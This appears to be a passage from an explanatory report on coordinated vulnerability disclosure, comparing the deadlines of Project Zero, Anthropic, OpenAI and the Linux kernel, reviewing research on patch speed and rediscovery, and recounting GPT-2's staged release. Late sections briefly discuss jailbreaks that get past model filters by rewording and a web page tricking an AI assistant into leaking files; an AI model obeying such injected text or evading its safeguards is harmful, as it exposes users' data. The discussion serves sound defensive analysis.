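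Its new rule is simple enough for a computer to apply, because each flaw becomes public a fixed number of days after it is reported. That number is still 90, so until the shorter deadlines begin, the new rule keeps quickly patched flaws private for longer than the old one did. Under the old rule, Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw that a vendor patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Both now become public on day 90, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date.

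Anthropic's disclosure deadline depends on when it reports a flaw to the vendor. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update on its programme for finding flaws with the model Mythos Preview, describes the policy as 90 days, which still applies to reports sent before 1 January 2027. Anthropic's policy page, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, now gives 30 or 45 days for reports sent from that date.

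Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same two reasons for the change, faster fixes and more frequent rediscovery. The company also disclosed that it had missed its own deadline on some serious flaws, which it had reported more than 90 days earlier and still not published. It gave the maintainers (the people who look after the affected projects) another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a limit three times as long as the new one.

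The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, usually keep a flaw private for seven days at most, and treat flaws found with AI as public from the start (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). Several researchers tend to report the same AI-found flaw on the same day, so the developers argue in their guide that "keeping it private would protect nobody" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Reporters post the fix and a description of it on a public mailing list, but send the code that triggers the flaw only to the maintainers.

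| Date of version | Organisation | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch |
| 22 September 2025 | OpenAI | No fixed deadline |
| 22 May 2026 | Anthropic | 90 days; full details about 45 days after a patch |
| 13 November 2026 | Project Zero | 90 days, patch or no patch; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| 16 November 2026 | Anthropic | From 1 January 2027: 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others; full details 30 days after a patch |
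| Late November 2026 | Linux kernel | Usually 7 days at most; none for AI-found flaws |

In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of each report, the vendor, the product and the date the deadline would expire. This change matters more for AI labs than the length of the deadline. Willis (2025) explained that a supplier, such as a chipmaker, may have a fix before the companies that use its parts have added it to their own products. Those companies can learn from an early notice that a flaw may affect their users. The announcement contains no technical details, so it gives attackers very little. But it shows that the vendor has something to fix, much as a list of tests without scores would show that a lab has results.

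### From report to publication

The table below follows an invented high-severity flaw through Anthropic's policy for 2027. The dates assume that Anthropic sends its report on 4 January.

| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Claude finds a possible flaw and a human researcher confirms it | Anthropic; no deadline is running yet |
| 4 January 2027 | Anthropic reports the flaw privately, with a suggested patch if it has one | Anthropic; the 30 days begin |
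| 19 January | If the vendor has not replied, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Anthropic |
| 25 January | The vendor releases a patch, if it is quick | The vendor |
| 3 February | If there is still no patch, Anthropic publishes anyway | The vendor can object but has no veto |
| 17 February | Publication after a 14-day extension, for a vendor that is making progress | The vendor asks, Anthropic decides |
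| 24 February | Full technical details, if the patch came out on 25 January | Anthropic |

If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for seven days instead of 30, with up to seven more on request. In the policy, Anthropic promises details for defenders after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but full technical details only 30 days after a patch. VulnCheck, a security company, called the same two statements in the earlier version contradictory. They are compatible if the first means enough information to protect a system and the second means enough to reproduce the attack, but the policy would be clearer if Anthropic spelled this out.

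Project Zero no longer grants extensions on request. The same report from Project Zero would become public on 4 April, even if the vendor needed 14 more days. The team still allows rare exceptions, and by July 2025 it had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 issues. The best-known exception was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which it kept private for 216 days. Under the rules in force in 2025, if a vendor said it would not fix a flaw, the team still published the details, along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer.

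OpenAI leaves vendors more control. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. But it may publish without consent if the vendor doesn't respond or fails to act with appropriate diligence. OpenAI judges what counts as diligence, and a vendor can't know in advance how long it has.

In all of these policies the finder has the most control, including some before the disclosure deadline starts running. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone. It was holding them back partly because maintainers could not handle more reports, which is a good reason, but no deadline applied to these flaws. This gap is much wider when a lab finds a flaw in its own model, because the finder and the vendor are the same company and nobody outside it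 knows that there is a deadline.

### Silence by contract and by government

A finder can also sign away the right to publish. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and some bounties forbid finders to publish without permission, even if the company never fixes the flaw. When Apple offered researchers special iPhones for security testing in 2020, its terms let Apple decide when a flaw could be published and banned researchers from discussing it until then. Ben Hawkes, who led Project Zero, said these restrictions prevented the team from taking part. Some AI labs' bounties also contain secrecy terms.

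Contracts can stop defenders, as well as the people who find flaws, from warning others. The roughly 50 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had signed confidentiality agreements, at first at their own request, an Anthropic spokeswoman said in remarks reported by Tech Brew. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, Quartz reported. On 18 May 2026 Anthropic changed its position and let users share information about threats with others who might be exposed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Partners had had access to the model for about six weeks by then.

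Governments sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret to exploit them. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited one Windows flaw for more than five years before it told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for attacking the flaw. In May the WannaCry worm used that tool to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. That November the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The officials review the undisclosed flaws every year, but they have no deadline for disclosing them.

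### The length of the deadline

Project Zero asked the vendors that receive most of its reports about shorter deadlines, and it is cutting the time in stages because of their objections. They feared that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still learning to patch faster. They also pointed out that engineers would work first on flaws with a deadline, ahead of worse ones without, and that some vendors might stop trying if a deadline was impossible to meet.

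Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether disclosure deadlines should depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that they shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to notice a severe flaw than a mild one. Anthropic sets a deadline of 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others. An attacker who finds a severe flaw can do more damage, which is a reason for a shorter deadline. But publishing a severe flaw before the patch is ready also does more damage, so severity doesn't clearly support either a shorter or a longer deadline.

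Fox (2026) of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's figures. In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws found by Mythos Preview that the company had reported. Anthropic said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which makes 30 days sound generous, but that average excludes flaws still waiting for a patch. Some of the reports were recent, but several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws of all severities that it had disclosed.

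Anthropic tries to reduce the work for maintainers by suggesting patches and agreeing on a pace before it sends a large batch of reports. Whether 30 days is long enough probably depends on who has to fix the flaw. Microsoft or Apple can move engineers to an urgent flaw, and a deadline gives them a reason to do so, but volunteers who maintain a project in their spare time often have nobody else to assign.

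## What disclosure rules achieved in software security

The case for a disclosure deadline, whether 90 days or 30, depends on vendors patching faster when they face publication and on users being safer as a result. Economists and computer scientists have tested both claims since the early 2000s, and the evidence for faster patches is much stronger than the evidence for safer users.

### Faster patches

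*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched public flaws and flaws they knew about only privately, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Immediate publication brought the patch forward by about 35 days. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days and raised that likelihood by 137%.

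A simple example shows how the two earlier figures are related. If a vendor with a private report has a 2% chance of patching each day, the patch takes 50 days on average. Publication raises the daily chance by 137%, to about 4.7%, which shortens the average wait to 21 days.

A deadline works by threatening publication, which may not have the same effect as publishing. In a theoretical model, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) showed that the threat should help. A vendor bears only part of the harm when attackers target its customers, so it patches later than would be best for everyone, and a shorter protected period makes it patch sooner. There is less data on threats. In the 2006 version of their study, Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline could explain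 this, but the researchers pointed instead to its closer contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis.

Vendors have a financial reason to care about announced flaws. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product.

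The main weakness in comparisons of public and private flaws is that people choose which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016), a blog post, reanalysed data from Arora's group covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch the public flaws. The blogger suggested that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer.

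However, the published coefficients seem to link private disclosure to faster patches. The blogger used a Cox regression, in which a positive coefficient means that the event, here a patch, tends to come sooner, and the averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. The model fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence in either direction, and it doesn't confirm that publication speeds up patches.

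Google's experience is better evidence on deadlines, because many fixes had taken over six months before its Project Zero team set any. By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 of the bugs the new team had found, 85% of them within 90 days (Google, 2015). By the end of July 2019, the team had made 1,585 bug reports, and vendors had missed the final deadline for only 66, according to Slashdot's *95.8% of All Bug Reports Are Fixed Before Deadline Expires*.

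The rise from 85% to about 96% is smaller than it looks, because the later figure also counts patches that arrived in the 14-day grace period. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, found that vendors fixed 84% of flaws reported from 2019 to 2021 within 90 days and another 10% in the grace period. The share fixed within 90 days had hardly changed since 2015, although the flaws and vendors were different.

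The remaining 5% were fixed late, but these percentages cover only flaws that vendors eventually fixed. Another eight flaws were past their deadline and still unfixed, and vendors had declined to fix 14 more. Counting the eight raises the share of missed deadlines to about 7%, and counting the 14 as well raises it to about 11%. That is still a good record, but leaving out unfixed flaws makes deadline statistics look better.

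Schoen also reported that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. The team's researchers choose their own targets, so an easier mix of vendors could produce the same trend. Applying the 2021 times to the 2019 mix of vendors still gives an average of 53 days, a fall of 14, so a shift among the biggest vendors doesn't explain the improvement. But about nine of those 14 days come from a mixed group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen cautions that this group's average may have dropped because the researchers looked at different products.

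The time to a fix also includes more than writing it. Some browsers' code is public, so Schoen could measure each stage separately.

| Browser | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

WebKit's developers wrote patches in less than two weeks, but users waited another two months for them. During that time, an attacker could find the fix in the public code and work out the flaw. A deadline met only when the patch reaches users is useful here because it puts pressure on shipping the patch as well as writing it.

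Project Zero never had a comparison group without a deadline. Schoen acknowledged that vendors may treat its reports unusually well because they trust the team and know it will publish. This supports the idea that the threat of publication works, but it also means 52 days is a poor guide to how quickly vendors fix bugs reported by others.

### Attacks before and after publication

A faster patch helps users less if publishing the flaw also brings more attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured attacks before and after flaws were made public. They looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. Using the security company Symantec's records of files downloaded on 11 million real computers, they checked when files that antivirus software later recognised as attacks had first appeared.

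"Before We Knew It" (2012) found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks targeted fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Attackers also watched for newly published flaws that nobody had exploited before. Of the disclosed flaws in the data that attackers exploited, they began using 42% within 30 days.

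These figures don't measure the harm that publication causes. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so Bilge and Dumitras couldn't observe what happens when only an honest researcher knows about a flaw. They counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but detections by antivirus software afterwards, which makes the exact multiple uncertain. They also counted attempted attacks, many of which must have failed on patched computers. Their method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, partly because it couldn't follow attacks made through websites or documents.

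Publishing a vulnerability seems to replace a long, quiet period of attacks on a few targets with a burst of attacks on many. Which is worse depends on who the targets are and how quickly everyone else installs the patch. A journalist whom a government is spying on may benefit greatly from disclosure, while a small business that never updates its computers may only face more attacks.

Other studies compared attacks on flaws that were secret, public or patched. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that disclosure made vendors respond quickly but increased the frequency of attacks, which then declined over time. In 2006 Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang reported on attacks against honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract intruders. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably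 because the patch revealed the flaw, while releasing one for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company and presented their results in 2011. When finders published immediately, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more targets. The total volume of attacks was slightly lower, possibly because defenders also reacted sooner. Publication usually makes attacks start earlier, but researchers disagree about whether it increases their total number.

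### How long a flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw secret would protect everyone if nobody else ever found it, so researchers have tried to measure rediscovery, which happens when a second person or group independently finds the same flaw. Ozment (2005) found that Microsoft credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

Two larger studies in 2017 reached different answers. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) got rare access to the records of a private group that wrote exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The group had more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unpatched when it found them. After a year, outsiders had typically found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in its stock. For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead searched vendors'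 records for duplicate reports and found a rate of 12.7%.

| Study | Flaws examined | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Microsoft credits more than one finder | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's stock, 2002–2016 | An outsider finds and discloses the flaw | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | A second party reports the same flaw | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

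The headline rates understate the gap. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which implies that someone else found at least 6% of Chrome's flaws within that time. In RAND's data, the figure was under 1% even after three months.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they looked at different kinds of flaw. People who report to Google or Mozilla often use similar automated tools on the same popular programs, so they find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers look for other flaws and use other methods, such as reading code by hand. The group they studied also had a reason to prefer flaws that would stay secret. Other people are likely to find the same flaws as a lab that uses a widely available model, but they may miss those found by a lab with a much stronger unreleased model, at least until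 rivals catch up.

Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet about it. RAND's data included a rediscovery only if an outsider disclosed the flaw, and the other study's data included one only if a second finder reported it. Both rates may therefore understate the chance that an attacker already knows about a flaw.

Duplicates were also harder to count than they seemed. In the July 2017 version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They then discovered that some of the duplicates in Google's records were automatic reports or repeat reports from the same person. In their October revision, they lowered the duplicate rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points and dropped the thought experiment about intelligence agencies.

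### Does finding flaws leave fewer of them?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that the evidence for this was weak. Consider someone who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If they disclose it, attackers will exploit it on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks *A*. If they stay silent, there is a probability *p* that a criminal will find the flaw later. In that case there is an extra cost *B*, from attacks while only criminals know, and then the same cost *A* when the flaw becomes public. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

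*p*(*A* + *B*) > *A*.

If the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only if *p* is above two-thirds. RAND's 14-year rediscovery rate of 40% is well below that. At 40%, the secret attacks would have to do at least one and a half times as much damage as the public ones. They might, since attackers save zero-days for valuable targets, but nobody has good figures for the damage from either kind.

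Rescorla estimated *p* by asking whether programs run out of flaws. If a program has few flaws, the discovery rate should fall as people fix them, and any remaining flaw has a good chance of being the next one found. If the rate stays constant, there may be so many flaws that a second person is unlikely to find the same one. He used a US government database to examine Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant fall in the discovery rate for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

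Combining all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a downward trend, but partly because the study period was too short for flaws in newer programs to be found long after release. On that trend, people find half of the remaining flaws in a little under three years. Rescorla argued that even if criminals would eventually find every flaw, it is better to suffer an attack later than now, just as it is better to pay a bill later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by a criminal would have to cost about 12% more than discovery by a researcher to justify disclosure, and at 12% a year, about 52% more. He thought even the lower figure unlikely, since large-scale secret attacks tend to attract attention.

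Rescorla deliberately made several assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as that every later finder would be a criminal. But he had no measure of how hard people were searching. If researchers worked harder each year, they could keep finding flaws at the same rate while the supply ran down. He also left out the possibility that fear of embarrassment makes vendors write safer software in the first place, saying there was no good data on it. The share-price losses that Telang and Wattal found give vendors a reason to write safer software, but do not show that vendors did so.

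Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered in 2006 with a cleaner data set. They studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system with detailed public records of every change, which let them date each flaw from the code itself instead of relying on a database's list of affected versions. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer of the flaws present at the start as time went on. The improvement was slow, with half of these flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years. Ozment's dissertation also describes the decline, along with strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaws.

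This refutes the idea that software always contains an unlimited supply of flaws, but not Rescorla's whole argument, because a slow decline was one of the cases he had considered. OpenBSD's developers are also known for checking old code unusually carefully, whereas a company that adds new features every month may create flaws as quickly as researchers remove them.

The calculation has also changed since 2005. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would reduce the damage from public attacks and make disclosure more attractive. Phones and browsers now install many updates automatically, which reduces *A*. AI that finds flaws increases *p*, because more people can find the same flaw. Both changes favour disclosure, but AI also helps attackers turn a patch into an attack within minutes, which increases *A* for anyone who updates late.

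### Faster attacks and overloaded maintainers

Attackers now seem to need much less time than they did in Bilge and Dumitras' data. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. VulnCheck, which tracks flaws that attackers have used, found evidence that 32.1% of the flaws it added in the first half of 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024.

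That share can rise even if attackers aren't getting faster. It includes zero-days, which attackers were using before publication, and defenders may have become better at noticing them. Both companies also count only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most published flaws, so a typical flaw is much less dangerous on its first day than these numbers imply. But for the flaws attackers do use, the figures support Project Zero's case against a 30-day wait after a patch.

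Maintainers are receiving more security reports than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer tool used in billions of devices, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security submissions looked like worthless AI output and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In January 2026 he announced that curl would end its bug bounty. Better models have since found many more real flaws, but maintainers have to patch these as well as check them, and most of the flaws Anthropic has disclosed still have no known patch.

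The older studies of patch speed mostly measured vendors with spare engineers, so the 29- and 35-day gains are more likely to hold for Microsoft than for a project like curl.

### The missing measure of harm

Deadlines probably speed up fixes. Arora's group found this effect in CERT/CC's records, and Google's results improved after it stopped letting vendors choose the date. Nobody has shown that total harm fell as a result. The studies count days, patches, alerts and malicious files, not stolen money, lost data or hospitals that can't treat patients. Victims often keep such losses private or never learn which flaw the attacker used. Deadlines also spread in the same years as automatic updates and better antivirus software, so even a reliably measured fall in losses would be hard to attribute to disclosure.

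The new rules could produce better evidence. Project Zero now gives early notice of each report, and Willis wrote that Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, would do the same. Outsiders can follow every report from the start, including those that vendors never fix. Project Zero's staged cuts to its deadline will also let researchers compare the same vendors before and after each change. A finder with thousands of flaws to report could assign deadlines at random within a safe range, then compare how soon patches arrived and how many computers attackers broke into.

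## When publishing a flaw helps attackers more than defenders

Anyone who finds a flaw today has to decide what to do with it long before such an experiment produces results. Since the early 2000s, a few researchers have built general models of when disclosure protects people and when it exposes them to attack. Most of this work started from software, where flaws can usually be fixed. Some flaws in AI models can be fixed too, but others have no known fix.

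### Help for attackers and help for defenders

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) asked how both could be good advice. He considered separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each effect can be large or small, which makes four cases.

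| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain, such as a street map | Open source, such as the code of a widely used program |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military, such as the position of a minefield | Information sharing, such as a warning that banks pass among themselves |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* gives the example of a military base that hides its booby traps. Intruders may get only one try at the base, but a hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times and learn from every failure. An army also knows who its own soldiers are and can order them to change their defences, while a software vendor can't warn millions of customers without warning attackers too.

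A chatbot on a lab's own servers falls between the base and the program. Anyone with an account can probe its filters repeatedly, but the lab can watch the attempts and close the account. If the lab releases the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), attackers can practise in private.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they already know. Swire thought open-source programmers assumed that attackers know everything relevant, much as some economists assume that share prices reflect even private information. Adam Shostack objected on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) that their argument only requires attackers to know enough already. That is plausible for a flaw in a popular browser, but much less so for a finding that took a lab months of work on an unreleased model.

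In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, proved that under ideal conditions openness helps both sides equally. After *t* hours of testing and repair, a large program fails at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. An hour of an attacker's searching then achieves only 1/λ as much. But the defenders' searching was also less productive, so their *t* hours removed only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours would have removed from an open program. The attacker's success rate against the closed program is

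(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*,

which is the same as against the open one.

The theorem that openness helps attackers and defenders equally assumes many independent bugs, which people find at random and vendors fix immediately, as Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* later spelled out. The theorem is mainly useful for finding what gives one side the advantage in a real case. Slow repairs favour attackers, for example, and IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software only after customers had reported it eight times.

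A very large number of rare bugs also favours attackers. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one, and would find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found the same bug. Language models probably have this problem in an extreme form, because they accept almost any text and nobody can list all the inputs that might get past their safeguards.

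Publishing one flaw can do much more damage if it leads people to related ones. Banks protect cash machine PINs with special processors, which few outsiders had studied before researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000. People soon found many more attacks, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. A published jailbreak could start a similar search for variants, though the lab could also learn from it how to block all the variants at once.

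### From software bugs to scientific knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the same question to AI research and listed factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

| Factor | Publishing is safer when |
|---|---|
| Attackers' other sources | They would find the knowledge themselves or get it from each other |
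| Attackers' ability to use it | They would also need rare skills, money or equipment |
| Defenders' other sources | They would otherwise miss the problem or the solution |
| People to work on a defence | Publication brings in many more of them |
| Existence of a good defence | A small change removes the weakness |
| Cost of spreading the defence | One organisation can install it for everyone |

Publishing a flaw most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who benefits therefore depends partly on what a lab publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that had nearly found it themselves, finished code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

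Researchers often argue that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument when deciding whether to publish, since every group in a field could use it as an excuse. They suggest asking which policy the whole field should follow. The chance that attackers will find the flaw on their own still matters, because a rule for researchers doesn't stop attackers from looking.

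### Counting the attacks

A simple rule combines several of these factors. Publish at once if

attack rate after publication × days to fix < attack rate while secret × days to fix while secret.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose attackers use a secret flaw once every ten days and a published one four times a day. The vendor would take 400 days to fix the flaw if nobody pressed it, and 30 days if the flaw were public. With a private report and a deadline, it would write a patch in 60 days, and users would need another five days after publication to install it.

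| Choice | Calculation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | 0.1 × 400 | 40 |
| Publish at once | 4 × 30 | 120 |
| Report privately, publish later | 0.1 × 60 + 4 × 5 | 26 |
| Keep it secret with a vendor that waits 2,000 days | 0.1 × 2,000 | 200 |

Immediate publication is the worst choice if the vendor would otherwise take 400 days to act, but it is better than secrecy if the vendor would take more than 1,200 days. A private report is the best choice here only because the vendor acts on it within 60 days.

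The result also depends on how often attackers already use the secret flaw. If they use it less than about once every 17 days, permanent secrecy leads to fewer attacks than a private report followed by publication. If they use it more than about 1.7 times a day, publishing at once is better than waiting 60 days for a patch. This is a reason to shorten deadlines when attacks have begun, as Anthropic's policy does.

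The rule counts every attack equally, however much damage it does, and assumes that attacks stop after the fix. Nobody knows the true rates for most flaws, but people who disagree about disclosure can use the rule to identify which number they disagree about.

### Flaws that outlast the patch

A hosted model, one that runs on the lab's own servers, can be easier to fix than ordinary software because the lab can add a filter centrally and users don't have to install anything. If the lab blocks a jailbreak three days after a private report, the expected number of attacks at the illustrative rates is 0.3, and publishing later adds none as long as the fix holds. If the flaw is published on the first day, the expected number is 12.

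But the fix may not hold, because anyone can reword a jailbreak, and a filter that recognises the original may miss the new version. Suppose the filter stops only three-quarters of the attacks that publication brings, leaving one a day, and the lab needs another 200 days for a deeper repair. Publishing the details after the first fix would then lead to 200 attacks in that time, compared with 20 if the lab kept the details secret. A lab often can show only that its latest tests no longer produce the bad behaviour, whereas a software vendor can usually point to the faulty line of code and show that it is gone.

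Labs can't recall released weights. They can publish a safer version, but anyone who kept the old one can still use it. The victim of a software flaw usually wants the patch, but when the flaw is a jailbreak of a downloaded model, the person running the model may be the attacker, who has good reason to refuse an update. Other flaws in released models are more like ordinary software bugs. If a web page can trick a company's AI assistant into leaking files, the company wants a better version and will probably install it.

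Knowledge that helps people build weapons may have no patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of 1960s research on uranium enrichment. Publishing it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it wouldn't have helped them build better bunkers. Similarly, scientists may learn how to make some viruses long before anyone has a vaccine. If a fix never comes, the number of days is unlimited on both sides of the rule, so only the attack rates matter. Over ten years, the illustrative rates give 365 attacks with secrecy and 14,600 with publication. For a weapon that could kill millions of people, even a small rise in the chance of a single attack would matter more than either total.

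Physical systems can also be hard to patch. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, much as some Victorians had objected to talk of lock-picking. In computer security a fix usually follows publication, but here the only complete fix was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

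### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers were borrowing ideas from software security before they had worked through these differences. In August 2018, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported a debate over whether computer scientists should sometimes withhold harmful results. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought they should, in rare cases. Scharre thought one reason to withhold a finding would be that it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Several experts suggested responsible disclosure as a model, and thought researchers might delay publishing a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready.

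In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It wrote unusually coherent text, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure", a term Microsoft had dropped in 2010. The company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

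Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a sensible precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while keeping it from academics, and had listed risks without seriously assessing them. It also called the comparison with responsible disclosure a "misplaced analogy". OpenAI had no vendor to notify and had set no date for full release. The weakness was in society, which couldn't prepare for convincing fake text without knowing about it.

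Other developers defended openness with arguments from computer security. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2 to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software flaws often stay private for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

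OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but also said that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.

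The absence of known misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI also said it couldn't be aware of every threat, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

The delay produced nothing like a patch. The closest candidate was a detector for machine-written text, and OpenAI's caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August the company had said a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time would falsely flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people. Publishing the detector helped defenders study it, but OpenAI admitted that it also helped anyone trying to evade it.

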